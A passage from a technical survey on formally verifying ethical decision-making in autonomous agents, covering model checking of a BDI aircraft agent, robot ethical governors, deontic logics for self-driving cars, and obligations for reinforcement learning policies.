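The agent is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) program. Its beliefs may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. A programmer supplies plans, each specifying what the agent does when a certain event occurs and certain beliefs hold. On the aircraft, this program makes only the high-level decisions, such as which route to take, and conventional control software flies it. The verifier can therefore check the decisions separately from the control software.

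In normal operation, the aircraft follows the programmer's plans. Dennis and colleagues assume that these plans are ethical and that someone has already verified them against the Rules of the Air, the regulations that pilots follow. The agent reasons about ethics only if no plan applies, or if it has tried a plan that does not seem to be working. It then requests new plans from a separate planning program, which labels each plan with the ethical concerns it risks violating, and the agent picks the most ethical one.

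In one of their scenarios, another aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, so the agent turns right, but the intruder stays on a collision course. The agent's own plans would only make it turn right again, and it does not reuse a plan that it has already tried for the same goal. The planner offers three others:

- turn left, which breaks the turn-right rule
- return to base, which risks a collision with an aircraft
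- make an emergency landing, which risks a collision with an aircraft, risks hitting objects on the ground and breaks a rule against flying below 500 feet

The agent turns left. When the intruder matches that turn too, the agent returns to base.

### The ethical policy and the order of plans

Dennis and Fisher restate the definitions from the 2016 article. An ethical principle E φ means that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow ¬φ. An ethical policy is a finite set of principles ordered by gravity. The order is total, but two principles can be equally grave. Every policy also includes a dummy principle that nothing can violate, ranked so that violating any real principle counts as worse than violating none.

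The aircraft's policy has four principles, from most to least serious: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage the aircraft and do not damage property. These principles are too abstract to apply directly. For example, moving ten metres to the left might endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. The conference version therefore gives each phase of flight its own list of concrete concerns, with higher numbers for more serious ones. A plan either violates a concern or does not, regardless of how badly, so a scratched wing counts the same as a wrecked aircraft.

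Let S₁ and S₂ be the sets of concerns that two plans violate. Plan 1 is more ethical than plan 2 if either of these conditions holds:

1. S₂ contains a concern more serious than every concern in S₁.
2. S₁ contains fewer concerns than S₂ at some rank, and the two sets match one for one at every higher rank.

If neither plan is more ethical than the other, they are equally ethical. (As printed, the first condition compares S₂ with itself, which no set could satisfy, so this wording follows the evident intention.) In effect, the agent counts violations at each rank, starting with the most serious, and stops at the first rank where the counts differ. The conference paper's low-fuel scenario shows how this works:

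| Landing site | Rank 5 | Rank 4 | Rank 3 | Rank 2 | Rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| field with power lines | | critical infrastructure | objects on the ground | low flying | own aircraft |
| field with people | people | | | low flying | |
| empty public road | | critical infrastructure | | low flying | |

The field with people loses at rank 5. The other two sites tie at rank 4, and the road wins at rank 3.

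Later slides by Dennis instead give the rule described earlier, which breaks ties by counting all the remaining violations. The two rules give different results for the robot that must injure either a patient or a visitor, so proving that an agent follows one does not prove that it follows the other.

### Checking the aircraft

The model checker runs the agent program and supplies every combination of the inputs that the verifier chooses to vary. Dennis lists three ways of varying them for the aircraft:

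- The plans have no fixed content, and each may violate any combination of concerns.
- The plans and their violations are fixed, but any combination of plans may be available.
- The plans and their violations are fixed, but each plan may succeed or fail.

The emergency landing study varies which plans are available. The aircraft may be able to land in a field with power lines, in a field with people, on an empty public road or in an empty field. Dennis and Fisher report that the researchers checked the behaviour for every combination, for example that the aircraft lands on the road only if the empty field is unavailable. Four options give 16 combinations, including the one with no site at all:

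| Sites available | Combinations | Least unethical choice |
|---|---|---|
| empty field, with or without others | 8 | empty field |
| no empty field, but the road, the power lines or both | 6 | road or power lines |
| only the field with people | 1 | field with people |
| none | 1 | none |

In this version, landing on the road or on the power lines violates only the principle about property, so the two landings are equally ethical. In the low-fuel scenario above, the road was better because the list of concerns was more detailed. Which landings comply therefore depends on how finely the designers divide their principles.

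The conference paper's verification uses the intruder scenario and varies whether each plan succeeds. The turn-right rule and the 500-foot rule both have rank 2, hitting objects on the ground has rank 3 and hitting an aircraft has rank 4. Dennis and colleagues proved four properties, one for each concern:

| If the chosen plan violates … | … every untried plan violates at least one of |
|---|---|
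| turn-right rule | turn-right rule, 500-foot rule, objects, aircraft |
| 500-foot rule | 500-foot rule, objects, aircraft |
| objects | objects, aircraft |
| aircraft | aircraft |

The model checker explored 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds for each property.

These four properties together imply that the agent never executes a plan it knows to be unethical unless it has no ethical plan to choose. If the chosen plan violates any concern, one of the four properties applies, and every untried plan must then violate a concern too. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) gives this simpler property as a result of this work.

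However, the four properties do not fix the whole order. Suppose an agent turned left, failed, and then made an emergency landing before trying to return to base. This would be the wrong choice, because the landing adds two violations to the risk of hitting an aircraft, but it would satisfy all four properties, because returning to base also risks hitting an aircraft and that concern is in every list. According to the conference paper, further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical option. One such property would be that the agent never makes an emergency landing before trying to return to base.

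The researchers call this verification preliminary. They had to give the agent extra beliefs just so the model checker could inspect them, and they leave open how well the approach scales.

### Governors for robots

A governor is a component that assesses a robot's options before the robot acts. Ronald Arkin's governor for military systems blocks any plan that violates its constraints. The governor that Dennis and colleagues verified in 2015 instead keeps the best of the available actions. It simulates each action and scores the outcome for people and for the robot. In their scheme, being safe scores 0, a collision scores 4 and falling into a hole scores 10. The governor keeps the actions with the lowest total for people and, among those, the ones with the lowest total for the robot. The robot picks whichever of these brings it closest to its goal.

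To verify the governor on its own, the researchers gave it four actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision and the robot in a collision. That makes 16 possibilities for each action and 65,536 for all four. The model checker confirmed that if a selected action leaves a human in the hole, so does every other action. If a selected action leaves the robot in the hole, every other action does the same, leaves a human in the hole or involves a human in a collision.

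In 2019, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues applied a similar approach to a controller for a real humanoid robot, with a second robot standing in for a human, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They used Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics as a test code because the laws are familiar and simple, not because they considered them adequate. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. The second requires it to obey humans unless this conflicts with the first. The third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two.

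The governor compares the robot's possible tasks in pairs, first by how far each task keeps the human from danger, then by how close it brings the robot to its assigned destination, and then by how far it keeps the robot from danger. Two tasks count as equal on human safety if both keep the human more than a threshold distance from danger, which was 1.5 metres in most of the experiments. Rules about waiting time and walking distance settle any remaining ties.

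For the case with two tasks, the researchers verified a property for each law:

- First law: the chosen task does not put the human in significant danger, or the other task puts the human in greater danger.
- Second law: if the other task would bring the robot closer to where a human sent it, that task puts the human in more danger.
- Third law: if the other task is safer for the robot, it is worse for the human or leaves the robot much further from where it was sent.

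Adding a third task made the search far larger:

| Case | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|
| two tasks | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| three tasks, no assumptions | unfinished | stopped after a week |
| three tasks, with assumptions | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

The assumptions require the comparisons between tasks to be consistent. If task 1 is better than task 2 and task 2 is better than task 3, then task 1 must be better than task 3. Two tasks also cannot each be better than the other. Without these assumptions, the model checker has to include cycles in which every task is worse than some other task. The governor then finds no best task and chooses nothing.

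Bremner and colleagues also checked a fourth property, that the governor eventually chooses some task. This check matters because the other three properties are conditional on the robot choosing a task, so a robot that never chose one would satisfy them. The model checker quickly found a counterexample to the fourth property without the assumptions about the comparisons, but confirmed the property with them. The researchers argue informally that the real comparisons satisfy these assumptions.

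In the experiments where the human was heading for danger, the robot compared five tasks: two from its ordinary controller and three for intercepting the human at different points. The largest verified case has three tasks, which the researchers consider sufficient because the governor generates three extra tasks, but the model checking did not cover a choice among five.

### Judging a choice by its alternatives

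Driving at 100 km/h on ice violates an invariant such as the caution rule, whatever else the car could have done. But whether an agent complies with "choose the least unethical plan available" depends on which other plans were available. Suppose two aircraft land on the same road and do the same damage. The first could otherwise have landed only among power lines, while the second could also have reached an empty field. Only the first complied, although a record of their positions and actions might be identical.

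In the notation used earlier, an agent complies if B ⊆ E, where E is the set of runs that comply with the rule. States that include only positions, speeds and similar quantities don't contain enough information to define E for this rule. Dennis and colleagues solve this by recording in the agent's beliefs which plans apply, which ones it has tried and which concerns each plan violates. The rule then becomes a condition on individual states, so the model checker can treat it as an ordinary invariant. A single run with this extra information is enough to reveal a violation, so the rule is not a hyperproperty.

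An accident investigator needs the same information. Bremner and colleagues built a robot with an "ethical black box", a timestamped log of the alternatives the robot considered, the scores of each and the reasoning behind its choice. An investigator could use the log to repeat the comparison and check whether the robot complied with Asimov's laws, which a video of it abandoning its errand would not show.

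A run may turn out badly even if every choice in it is the least unethical one available. Dennis and colleagues tested their governor in a simulated five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. Two simulated humans each had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step. The robot could move in a straight line to any square, and could divert a human by getting in the way. Neither human was in danger at first, so the robot went to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal, which put the hole between it and the second human. A probabilistic model checker showed that the first human never fell in, but the second fell in 71.875% of the time.

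The governor simulates only one action ahead, so it cannot detect that moving to the corner will leave the robot with no good options later. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. Proving that each choice was the least unethical one available would not reveal the danger to the second human. The researchers found this danger by modelling the robot together with its surroundings, although the grid was only a rough model. In earlier experiments with physical robots, the robot rescued at least one of the two "humans" in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

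### The agent's beliefs and options

The 2016 article claims only that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner labels a field as empty when people are camping there, the aircraft can land on them and still comply. The robot that follows Asimov's laws predicts people's movements by assuming that they walk in a straight line to some object and do not know which objects are dangerous. If someone is about to turn away from a hazard, the robot may disobey an order so that it can block them, even though they were never in danger. It still satisfies the verified properties, because they concern what the robot has calculated.

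The result also depends on which plans the agent has. If the planner never generates a plan to land in the empty field, landing on the road complies. A poor planner therefore makes compliance easier, and the same landing can become a violation if the planner improves. The conference paper used hard-coded options for each scenario instead of a general planner. The rule against reusing plans narrows the options further. Suppose the aircraft's left turn fails because the intruder copies it, and the intruder then stops copying. Another left turn might now work, but the agent has excluded it and may make an emergency landing instead, which would still fully comply with its policy.

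Mistakes in the policy do not affect the proof either. In another scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff or continue towards a manned aircraft. The conference paper ranks a collision with the manned aircraft as the most serious concern, and the agent turns left. But the program printed in the paper gives the four ranks in reverse order. Under the paper's definition, an agent with those ranks would continue towards the manned aircraft, and a verifier could still prove that it always followed its policy.

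Verifiers can check some of these conditions separately, such as whether the planner's labels are accurate and whether it finds the empty field when there is one. For assumptions about the surroundings, Bremner and colleagues describe a method that uses the same specification to generate both the environment for the model checker and a monitor for the working robot. The monitor can react when the surroundings violate an assumption and the proof therefore no longer applies.

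### Choices that the policy does not cover

One objection to the aircraft's design is that the agent considers ethics only when it compares plans. Mermet and Simon's invariants apply to every action, even when the agent considers no alternative. Dennis similarly distinguishes "constraint-based" systems, in which a separate component handles ethics, from "global" systems, which treat every decision as an ethical one. The aircraft's design is constraint-based and uses ethical reasoning as a fallback.

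Suppose an aircraft approaches head-on and there is a hot-air balloon to the right. Turning right is one of the programmer's ordinary plans, so the agent turns right without comparing that plan with any other. By the time the agent learns that the plan has failed, it may have hit the balloon. The assumption that ordinary plans are ethical does not help, because proving that they follow the Rules of the Air shows only that they are legal. According to the conference paper, people expect a human pilot to break those rules if necessary to save lives.

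The policy partly answers the objection. It ranks legal rules and harms together, so once a comparison begins, the aircraft can break the turn-right rule to avoid a collision. But the policy does not specify when the comparison should begin. To cover the balloon case, the designers would have to add a requirement, such as comparing alternatives whenever the current plan risks violating a concern, and the verifier would have to prove that the agent meets it.

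Bremner and colleagues' robot comes closer to this. Its governor re-evaluates the robot's tasks about once a second, even when nothing has gone wrong. If every task from the ordinary controller would leave the human too close to danger, the governor generates the three interception points as new options. Without this step, the robot could satisfy the first law's ban on inaction only if its controller happened to include a rescue among its tasks. But only danger to a human triggers this step, so the governor doesn't generate new options when every task endangers only the robot.

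### Uncertain outcomes and unranked theories

The aircraft's planner lists the concerns that a plan risks violating but not how likely each violation is, so a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone counts the same as a near certainty. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) points out that the earlier ordering of plans assumes actions with definite outcomes. Its planner handles sequences of actions with uncertain outcomes and can work with several moral theories even if nobody has ranked them.

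The planner relies on hypothetical retrospection, a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which people judge a decision by imagining how they would look back on it after each possible outcome. The planner's version compares strategies, each of which fixes an action for every state and time. An outcome gives reason for regret under a moral theory if another strategy could have turned out better and also had better prospects at the time of the decision. The planner chooses the strategy with the lowest probability of regret, which the researchers call the strategy's non-acceptability.

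In their main example, Hal has lost his insulin and will get more in two hours. If he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour, so he survives with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. He could instead steal insulin from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. Both then survive with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. Waiting leads to 0.84 expected deaths and stealing to 0.5. One theory counts deaths, and another forbids any chance of breaking the law. Applied to just these two strategies, the definition gives:

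| Ranking of the theories | Regret if Hal waits | Regret if Hal steals | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| fewer deaths first | 0.84 | 0 | steal |
| law first | 0 | 1 | wait |
| unranked | 0.84 | 1 | wait |

If the theories are not ranked, Hal has reason to regret stealing whatever happens, because waiting would have broken no law. He has reason to regret waiting only if he dies. He should therefore wait, although he will probably die. People who find this unacceptable can rank the theories, but the method provides no way to choose the ranking.

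An agent can violate this rule even when the outcome is good. For example, if preventing deaths comes first, Hal chooses the wrong strategy by waiting, even if he survives. To judge whether an agent complied, an investigator would need to know its alternatives and the probabilities it used.

Kolker and colleagues tested the planner on a longer version of the example, with 10-minute steps over 200 minutes and different combinations of theories. The planner took between 52 and 77 milliseconds on a laptop. In three of the seven set-ups, even the best strategy left some probability of regret. The researchers contrast their approach with one that treats a moral principle as a fixed constraint, which may leave no acceptable strategy.

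*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023), which introduced this version of the procedure for single actions, suggests two ways to use it. The procedure could be a module on top of an existing system, much like Arkin's governor, or it could make all of an agent's decisions, weighing the agent's goals alongside the ethical arguments. The second design would avoid the objection about the balloon, because the agent would compare its ordinary plans too. But a verifier would then have to show that no available strategy has a lower probability of regret than the chosen one. The number of strategies grows very quickly, and two possible actions at each of 20 decision points already give more than a million.

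## Model checking of obligations stated in deontic logic

The properties checked on the aircraft and the robots describe what an agent does, even when they compare its choice with the alternatives. An obligation such as "the car ought to yield" differs because it can be true of a car that fails to yield. Some researchers state such obligations in deontic logic and have built model checkers for them.

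### What an agent does and what it ought to do

Model checkers usually take properties written in a temporal logic. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a formula is true or false of a single run. The formula G p means p holds now and at every later moment, and F p means p holds now or later. For example, the caution rule becomes G(ice → speed ≤ 30).

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, distinguish four statements about a car: it will change lanes, it can change lanes, it sees to it that it changes lanes, and it ought to change lanes. The first may be true only because the car hits a slippery patch, and the last may be true even if the car stays in its lane.

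LTL has no operator for "ought". If a designer writes "the car ought always to keep p" as G p, the formula cannot describe a car that has this duty and breaks it, because G p implies p. It also cannot be used to state what the car should do after a breach, because "G p and not p" is a contradiction.

A verifier often doesn't need the deontic operator. To check the caution rule, it only has to prove B ⊆ E, where E is the set of compliant runs defined by the formula above. LTL is enough whenever someone can write a formula that defines the compliant runs, which is harder when rules refer to permissions and to breaches of other rules.

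### A privacy law in temporal logic

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that LTL may be unsuitable for such rules. His example is a fictional Privacy Act, based on Australian law, with three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
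3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information.

Suppose a company without a court order collects personal and medical information on Monday, then destroys the personal information unread on Tuesday. Section 2 excuses the collection of personal information. But the company never had permission to collect it, so section 3 prohibited collecting medical information. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all agreed that the company had acted illegally.

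Section 2 works like a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that arises once someone has broken another duty, such as the ward robot's duty to alert a nurse after leaving a call unanswered. Logicians usually write such duties as a pair, "p is obligatory" and "if not p, then q is obligatory". Governatori thinks this form is too broad for the Act, because it would also require a company to destroy data collected under a court order. He defines a narrower type, the compensatory obligation, which arises only from an actual violation. Someone who fulfils it is in a legal position, though a less ideal one than if there had been no violation.

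In his LTL version of the Act, C stands for a court order, A for collecting personal information, B for destroying it and D for collecting medical information. He adds the symbol ⊗ for compensation. The formula "¬A ⊗ B" is true if A never happens, or if A happens and B happens at the same time or later.

| Norm | Formula | Why it is true of the company |
|---|---|---|
| without an order, do not collect personal information, or else destroy it | ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B) | the company destroyed it |
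| an order permits collecting personal information | C → F A | there was no order |
| if personal collection is forbidden, so is medical | G ¬A → G ¬D | A happened |
| if personal collection is permitted, so is medical | F A → F D | A and D both happened |

All four formulas are true, so by this test the company complied with the Act. This result is wrong because the formulas express "A is permitted" as F A, which means that A will happen. Governatori chose this because deontic logic usually treats permission as the absence of a prohibition, and "not G ¬A" is equivalent to F A. Lawful conduct can also fail this test. The second formula is false if a company has a court order but never uses it. The fourth is false if a company illegally collects only personal information and then destroys it, although the Act excuses this.

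Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation. They divide all runs into three groups using ordinary LTL:

- fully compliant: G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D)), meaning that nobody ever collects anything without an order
- weakly compliant: F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G(¬C ∧ A → F B) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D), meaning that someone collects personal information without an order, destruction follows each time, and nobody collects medical information without an order
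- violating: F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B))), meaning that someone without an order collects medical information, or collects personal information that is never destroyed

Every run belongs to exactly one group, and the company's run is in the third.

Governatori had already conceded that only one encoding fails. His remaining complaint is that people must work out which runs are lawful before they can write the correct formulas. This doesn't prevent a proof that B ⊆ E, which needs only a correct E, but it makes mistakes in E more likely. If parliament let companies collect personal information with the person's consent, section 3 would automatically extend the permission to medical information. Someone would have to notice this and replace C with "C or consent" everywhere in the LTL formulas, which is easy with three sections but not with several hundred that refer to one another.

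Switching to a deontic logic does not necessarily prevent the mistake either. Governatori says the paradox is easy to reproduce in standard deontic logic. He suspects it affects any logic in which "permitted" means "true in at least one legal state", because the state of a company that has made amends counts as legal.

### Obligations derived from values

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use dominance act utilitarianism, a logic that Horty published in 2001. It represents time as a tree in which each branching point is a moment and each complete path is a history. An action is the set of histories that remain possible after the agent takes it. An agent sees to it that p if p holds in all of those histories, whatever other agents do.

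Every history also has a number for how good it is. For a given combination of the other agents' actions, one action does at least as well as another if its worst history is no worse than the other's best. It dominates the other if it does at least as well for every such combination and better for at least one. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it. An agent ought to see to it that p if every optimal action guarantees p.

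Suppose a car is merging and another driver may or may not yield:

| | Other driver yields | Other driver does not yield |
|---|---|---|
| brake | 5 | 4 |
| continue | 10 | 0 (collision) |

Neither action dominates the other, so both are optimal and the car has no obligation to brake. If continuing were worth only 3 when the other driver yields, braking would be better in both cases, so the car ought to brake. It also ought to see to it that there is no collision, since braking guarantees this.

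The car's obligations therefore come from the numbers its designers assign. A model checker for this logic tests whether those numbers produce the obligations the designers want. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas stress that an agent can have an obligation without meeting it, so a car that ought to brake may still continue. To conclude that the car's runs have the obligatory property, someone must also prove that the car always takes an optimal action.

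Obligations in this logic can also disappear after a breach. Someone who ought to visit an ill relative today or tomorrow, and does not go today, should presumably go tomorrow. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that the duty to go tomorrow follows if staying away today was optimal. If it was not, the duty may lapse unless the model meets a further condition. A designer who wants another duty to replace a broken one must therefore check for that duty separately.

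### Rules for self-driving cars

Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that is supposed to prevent all accidents if every car follows it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalise four of the rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, right-of-way is given and not taken, and you need not wait forever for a perfect gap to change lanes. They consider the other two, on limited visibility and on avoiding accidents, too vague to formalise.

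The first rule has two plausible versions. In one, the car ought to see to it that it does not hit the car ahead. If a collision becomes inevitable, this obligation no longer holds, because no action can guarantee that the car avoids it. The definition then oddly implies that the car ought to see to it that it collides, since every optimal action guarantees a collision. In the other version, the car ought to refrain from deliberately causing a collision, where a collision is deliberate only if it was not inevitable. When a collision is inevitable, this obligation still holds, and the car satisfies it trivially.

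The right-of-way rule is harder to write. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first try "the car does not proceed, or everyone gives it right-of-way". If the car is sliding on a wet road and cannot stop, it can satisfy only the second half, so it ought to make everyone else give way. They reject this consequence as unreasonable and change the rule to "if the car has not been granted right-of-way, it does not proceed". But the new rule is equivalent to "the car has been granted right-of-way or does not proceed", so their theorem implies that the sliding car still ought to see to it that it is granted right-of-way.

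They also derive an undesirable consequence from RSS, which makes a car responsible only for avoiding accidents between itself and other cars. The car therefore need not refrain from facilitating an accident between two others. In this logic, deliberately not refraining from something is equivalent to doing it, so RSS allows a car to facilitate such an accident, for example by braking repeatedly until the car behind brakes too and a third car hits the second.

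The braking example does not fit the formula exactly. A car deliberately sees to an accident only if its action guarantees the accident, and repeated braking usually just makes one more likely. Strictly, the derivation shows that RSS permits a car to make an accident between others certain, which is rarer and worse.

### Checking whether a car has an obligation

The model checker works on an automaton, a diagram of states and transitions in which each transition has a weight. A further function turns the weights along a run into a single value. It could take the smallest weight, for example, so that a run is as good as its narrowest escape from a collision. To check whether the agent ought to see to it that p, the algorithm does the following:

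1. For each action available at the start, it builds a copy of the automaton in which every run begins with that action.
2. It computes the best and worst values that runs of each copy can have.
3. It discards an action if another action's worst value is higher than this action's best. The actions that remain are optimal.
4. For each optimal action, it uses an ordinary model checker to test whether p holds in every run of the copy. The obligation exists if all the copies pass.

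The running time grows linearly with the size of the automaton but exponentially with the length of the formula. As printed, the algorithm compares the actions' whole ranges of values instead of comparing their values for each combination of the other agents' actions. If, in the merging example, braking were worth 5 or 1 and continuing 4 or 0, depending on the other agents' actions, braking would dominate by the definition. But the ranges overlap, so the algorithm would keep both actions and miss the obligation to brake.

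Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested the algorithm on a published controller that merges a car onto a highway and lets it exit. The model checker found that the car has an obligation to avoid collisions, whether forever or just at the next step, only in the state where it has abandoned the merge. In every other state, none of its actions guarantees safety, because another driver can still hit it. The car lacks the obligation even on the condition that no collision ever happens, because avoiding collisions still depends on both drivers.

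They then added a second car that causes a collision only if it drives aggressively while the first refuses to yield. They checked this version with two sets of weights:

| Statement about the merging car | Original controller | Second car added, yielding valued highly | Second car added, not yielding valued highly |
|---|---|---|---|
| it ought to avoid a collision at the next step | false | true | false |
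| it may deliberately proceed before it has right-of-way | false | false | true |

The last two columns describe the same car with the same possible movements but different weights, so a designer can use the checker to find out what a set of weights implies. A designer who meant to give the car a duty of care would see from the last column that the weights do not produce one.

### Obligations over a whole policy

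A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards which actions to choose. Researchers usually model its task as a Markov decision process, which specifies the states, the available actions, the probability of each result and the rewards. A policy determines what the agent does in each state. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, state the obligations of such agents in expected act utilitarianism, in which the optimal action is the one with the highest expected value.

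In the merging example, suppose the other driver yields 90% of the time. Continuing is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average and braking is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.9, so the car ought to continue and accept a 10% chance of a collision. If the other driver yields only 10% of the time, continuing is worth 1 and braking is worth 4.1, so the car ought to brake.

The 2024 paper adds strategic obligations, which apply to a whole policy. An agent has a strategic obligation to ensure p if every optimal policy ensures p. Such an obligation can include a probability, such as "avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75".

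To check a strategic obligation, the algorithm computes an optimal policy, deletes every action that the policy does not use, and uses a probabilistic model checker to test whether the remaining system satisfies p. If several policies are optimal, it checks only one. Another optimal policy may violate p, so the algorithm can report an obligation that does not exist under the definition. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say the algorithm could be changed to check all optimal policies.

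They tried it on a model of a cart that balances a pole, with 50,000 states, 15 actions per state and more than three million transitions. Checking a strategic obligation took 21 to 25 seconds for the formulas they list, while checking whether any policy could ensure the same property took 47 to 63 seconds.

The algorithm can also check contrary-to-duty obligations. In one test, a drone had a duty to reach a checkpoint at its next step with probability at least 0.7. The researchers forced it north instead, as the wind might, and confirmed that it then had a duty to return to the start with probability at least 0.6.

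### Changing a policy to meet an obligation

In the paper's main example, a drone flies biohazardous material to a hospital in high wind. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise takes the drone in another direction. The drone gains 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 point at every other square, so the best policy is to take the shortest route, which leads over a children's playground. The designers want the drone to avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75.

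The researchers change the policy and leave the rewards alone. For each state and action, they calculate how a small increase in the chance of taking that action would affect the probability of avoiding the playground, and how it would affect the expected reward. They then adjust the policy in small steps and compare three ways of doing so:

| Method | Probability of avoiding the playground | Expected reward |
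|---|---|---|
| no change | near 0 | 142 |
| mix the policy with the safest one | at least 0.75 in about the first half of the mixtures | highest for the safest policy itself |
| follow the average of both calculations | near 1 | just under 110 |
| improve safety when below 0.75, and otherwise reward | around 0.75 | almost 120 |

The alternating method in the last row keeps the most reward, but the probability oscillates around the threshold. A verifier would still have to check the particular policy that the designers install.

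This experiment uses "obligation" in a different sense from the definition. Under the definition, the drone's obligations follow from its rewards, which favour the route over the playground before and after the change, so it never acquires an obligation to avoid the playground. It even has an obligation to make flying over the playground likely, since the optimal policy ensures this. The new policy satisfies a requirement that the designers added separately from the rewards.

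Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, address this difference by assuming two rewards, one for the agent's mission and another, which nobody writes down, for its obligations. They acknowledge that this may be circular, because designers might need a logical statement of the obligation to say which histories the second reward should favour, and would then no longer need the reward. In practice the verifier checks a probabilistic temporal formula, so the result is again a claim about what the agent does.

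When the formula includes a probability, no single run can violate the requirement, as with a requirement on mean response time. A drone that avoids the playground in 80% of flights complies, even though it sometimes flies over the children.

Makarova and Abbas's algorithm changes the action in one state at a time and accepts only actions that keep the probability of success above the threshold. They conclude that the policy satisfies the requirement after every change, but the test as printed assumes that the agent returns to its old policy after one step. For example, a robot that is certain to reach its goal would still be certain to reach it after waiting once, so the test accepts waiting. If waiting earns more reward, the new policy makes the robot wait forever, and it never reaches its goal. Makarova and Abbas checked the final policies in their experiments, and anyone using the algorithm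 would need to do the same.

The methods are less reliable when the agent does not know the rewards in advance. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas generated 24 grids of 12 by 12 squares. Each coin on a grid was worth 5 points, but agents were required to avoid squares with coins with probability above 0.75. During training, a "shield" blocked any action that would violate this requirement. With the alternating method, the average probability of compliance rose but levelled out below 0.75. Without the shield, agents that pursued only reward and relied on the shield to comply would have complied less than 20% of the time on average.

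### What happens to conflicts

Two incompatible obligations cannot both hold in these utilitarian logics. An agent with finitely many actions has at least one optimal action, and it ought to see to p only if every optimal action guarantees p. If the agent ought to see to p and ought to see to q, then every optimal action guarantees both, but no action guarantees both p and ¬p. The logics therefore include axiom D, agglomeration and a form of "ought implies can". Mary, for example, cannot have a duty to be at the airport and another to be at the gym at the same time.

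For the car on an icy highway, the values its designers assign take the place of the composite ethical rule. If they favour driving slowly, the car ought to keep to 30 and has no obligation to do 80. If both options are optimal and all others are worse, its only obligation is to do one or the other. A verdict that the car "has the obligation to keep to 30" is evidence that its designers gave caution the highest value in that situation. But the logic does not record that the car broke the respect rule.

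Conflicts between agents disappear because these logics assume that agents can carry out any combination of their available actions together. For example, the two robots must each get through a narrow door by noon, but there is time for only one. If each had an action that guaranteed getting through, both could take it and succeed, which is impossible. At most one robot can therefore have such an action, so in these logics at most one can have the duty, even though the hospital may well have given it to both.

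Most of the recent logics also exclude conflicts or settle them by maximising a value. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, use no values and label some of each agent's actions as allowed. They assume that every agent always has at least one allowed action and prove that a program can decide whether any formula of their logic is valid. They consider marking each duty with the person to whom the agent owes it, which would give Mary a separate duty to each friend, but leave open how such duties combine into what she ought to do overall. In Cignarale's *From Actions to Obligations* (2026), agents ought to take the actions with the highest expected deontic value. Makarova and Abbas write that they are "not (yet) concerned with normative conflicts".

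The basic models in *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) start from weaker assumptions and allow an ideal that the agents cannot bring about, even together. An agent in such a model may have an obligation that no behaviour satisfies, and a verdict of non-compliance is then no evidence of how well its makers designed it.

Applied work tends to turn obligations into conditions on behaviour. *Formal Raising* (2026) reports that Ghosh and Smith build models in which each action is obligatory, permissible or forbidden, then analyse them with temporal logic and model checking. It also reports that Priya and Rao use a deontic temporal logic to verify properties such as fairness and explainability. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) uses a similar logic to state the duties of researchers who study mental health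 with financial data, and compiles those duties into constraints for verification. As with invariants, conflicting duties must be ranked first.

Labeling each obligation with its source is one way to keep a conflict visible. *A temporal logic of epistemic and normative justifications* (2021) applies this method to an ancient puzzle. Euathlus agreed to pay his teacher Protagoras once he had won his first case, but took no cases, so Protagoras sued him for the fee. If Euathlus loses, the verdict requires him to pay but the contract does not, and if he wins, the reverse is true. In standard deontic logic combined with LTL, the two men's arguments produce an explicit contradiction as soon as the court rules. Labeling one obligation with the contract and the other with the verdict keeps the description consistent. A verifier could then prove that Euathlus complies with the contract, or with the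 verdict, but would need a ranking of the two to prove that he does what he ought to do.

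## General limits on deciding whether an agent complies

Each proof described so far covers one agent or one small family of agents, and someone had to build a model for it. A regulator might prefer a single program that takes any agent's code and any rule and reports whether the agent complies. Brennan (2023) argues in *AI Ethical Compliance is Undecidable* that no such program can exist, although compliance can be decided for some systems on some inputs. The argument rests on two results about what computers can calculate, the halting problem and Rice's theorem.

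### From the halting problem to ethical rules

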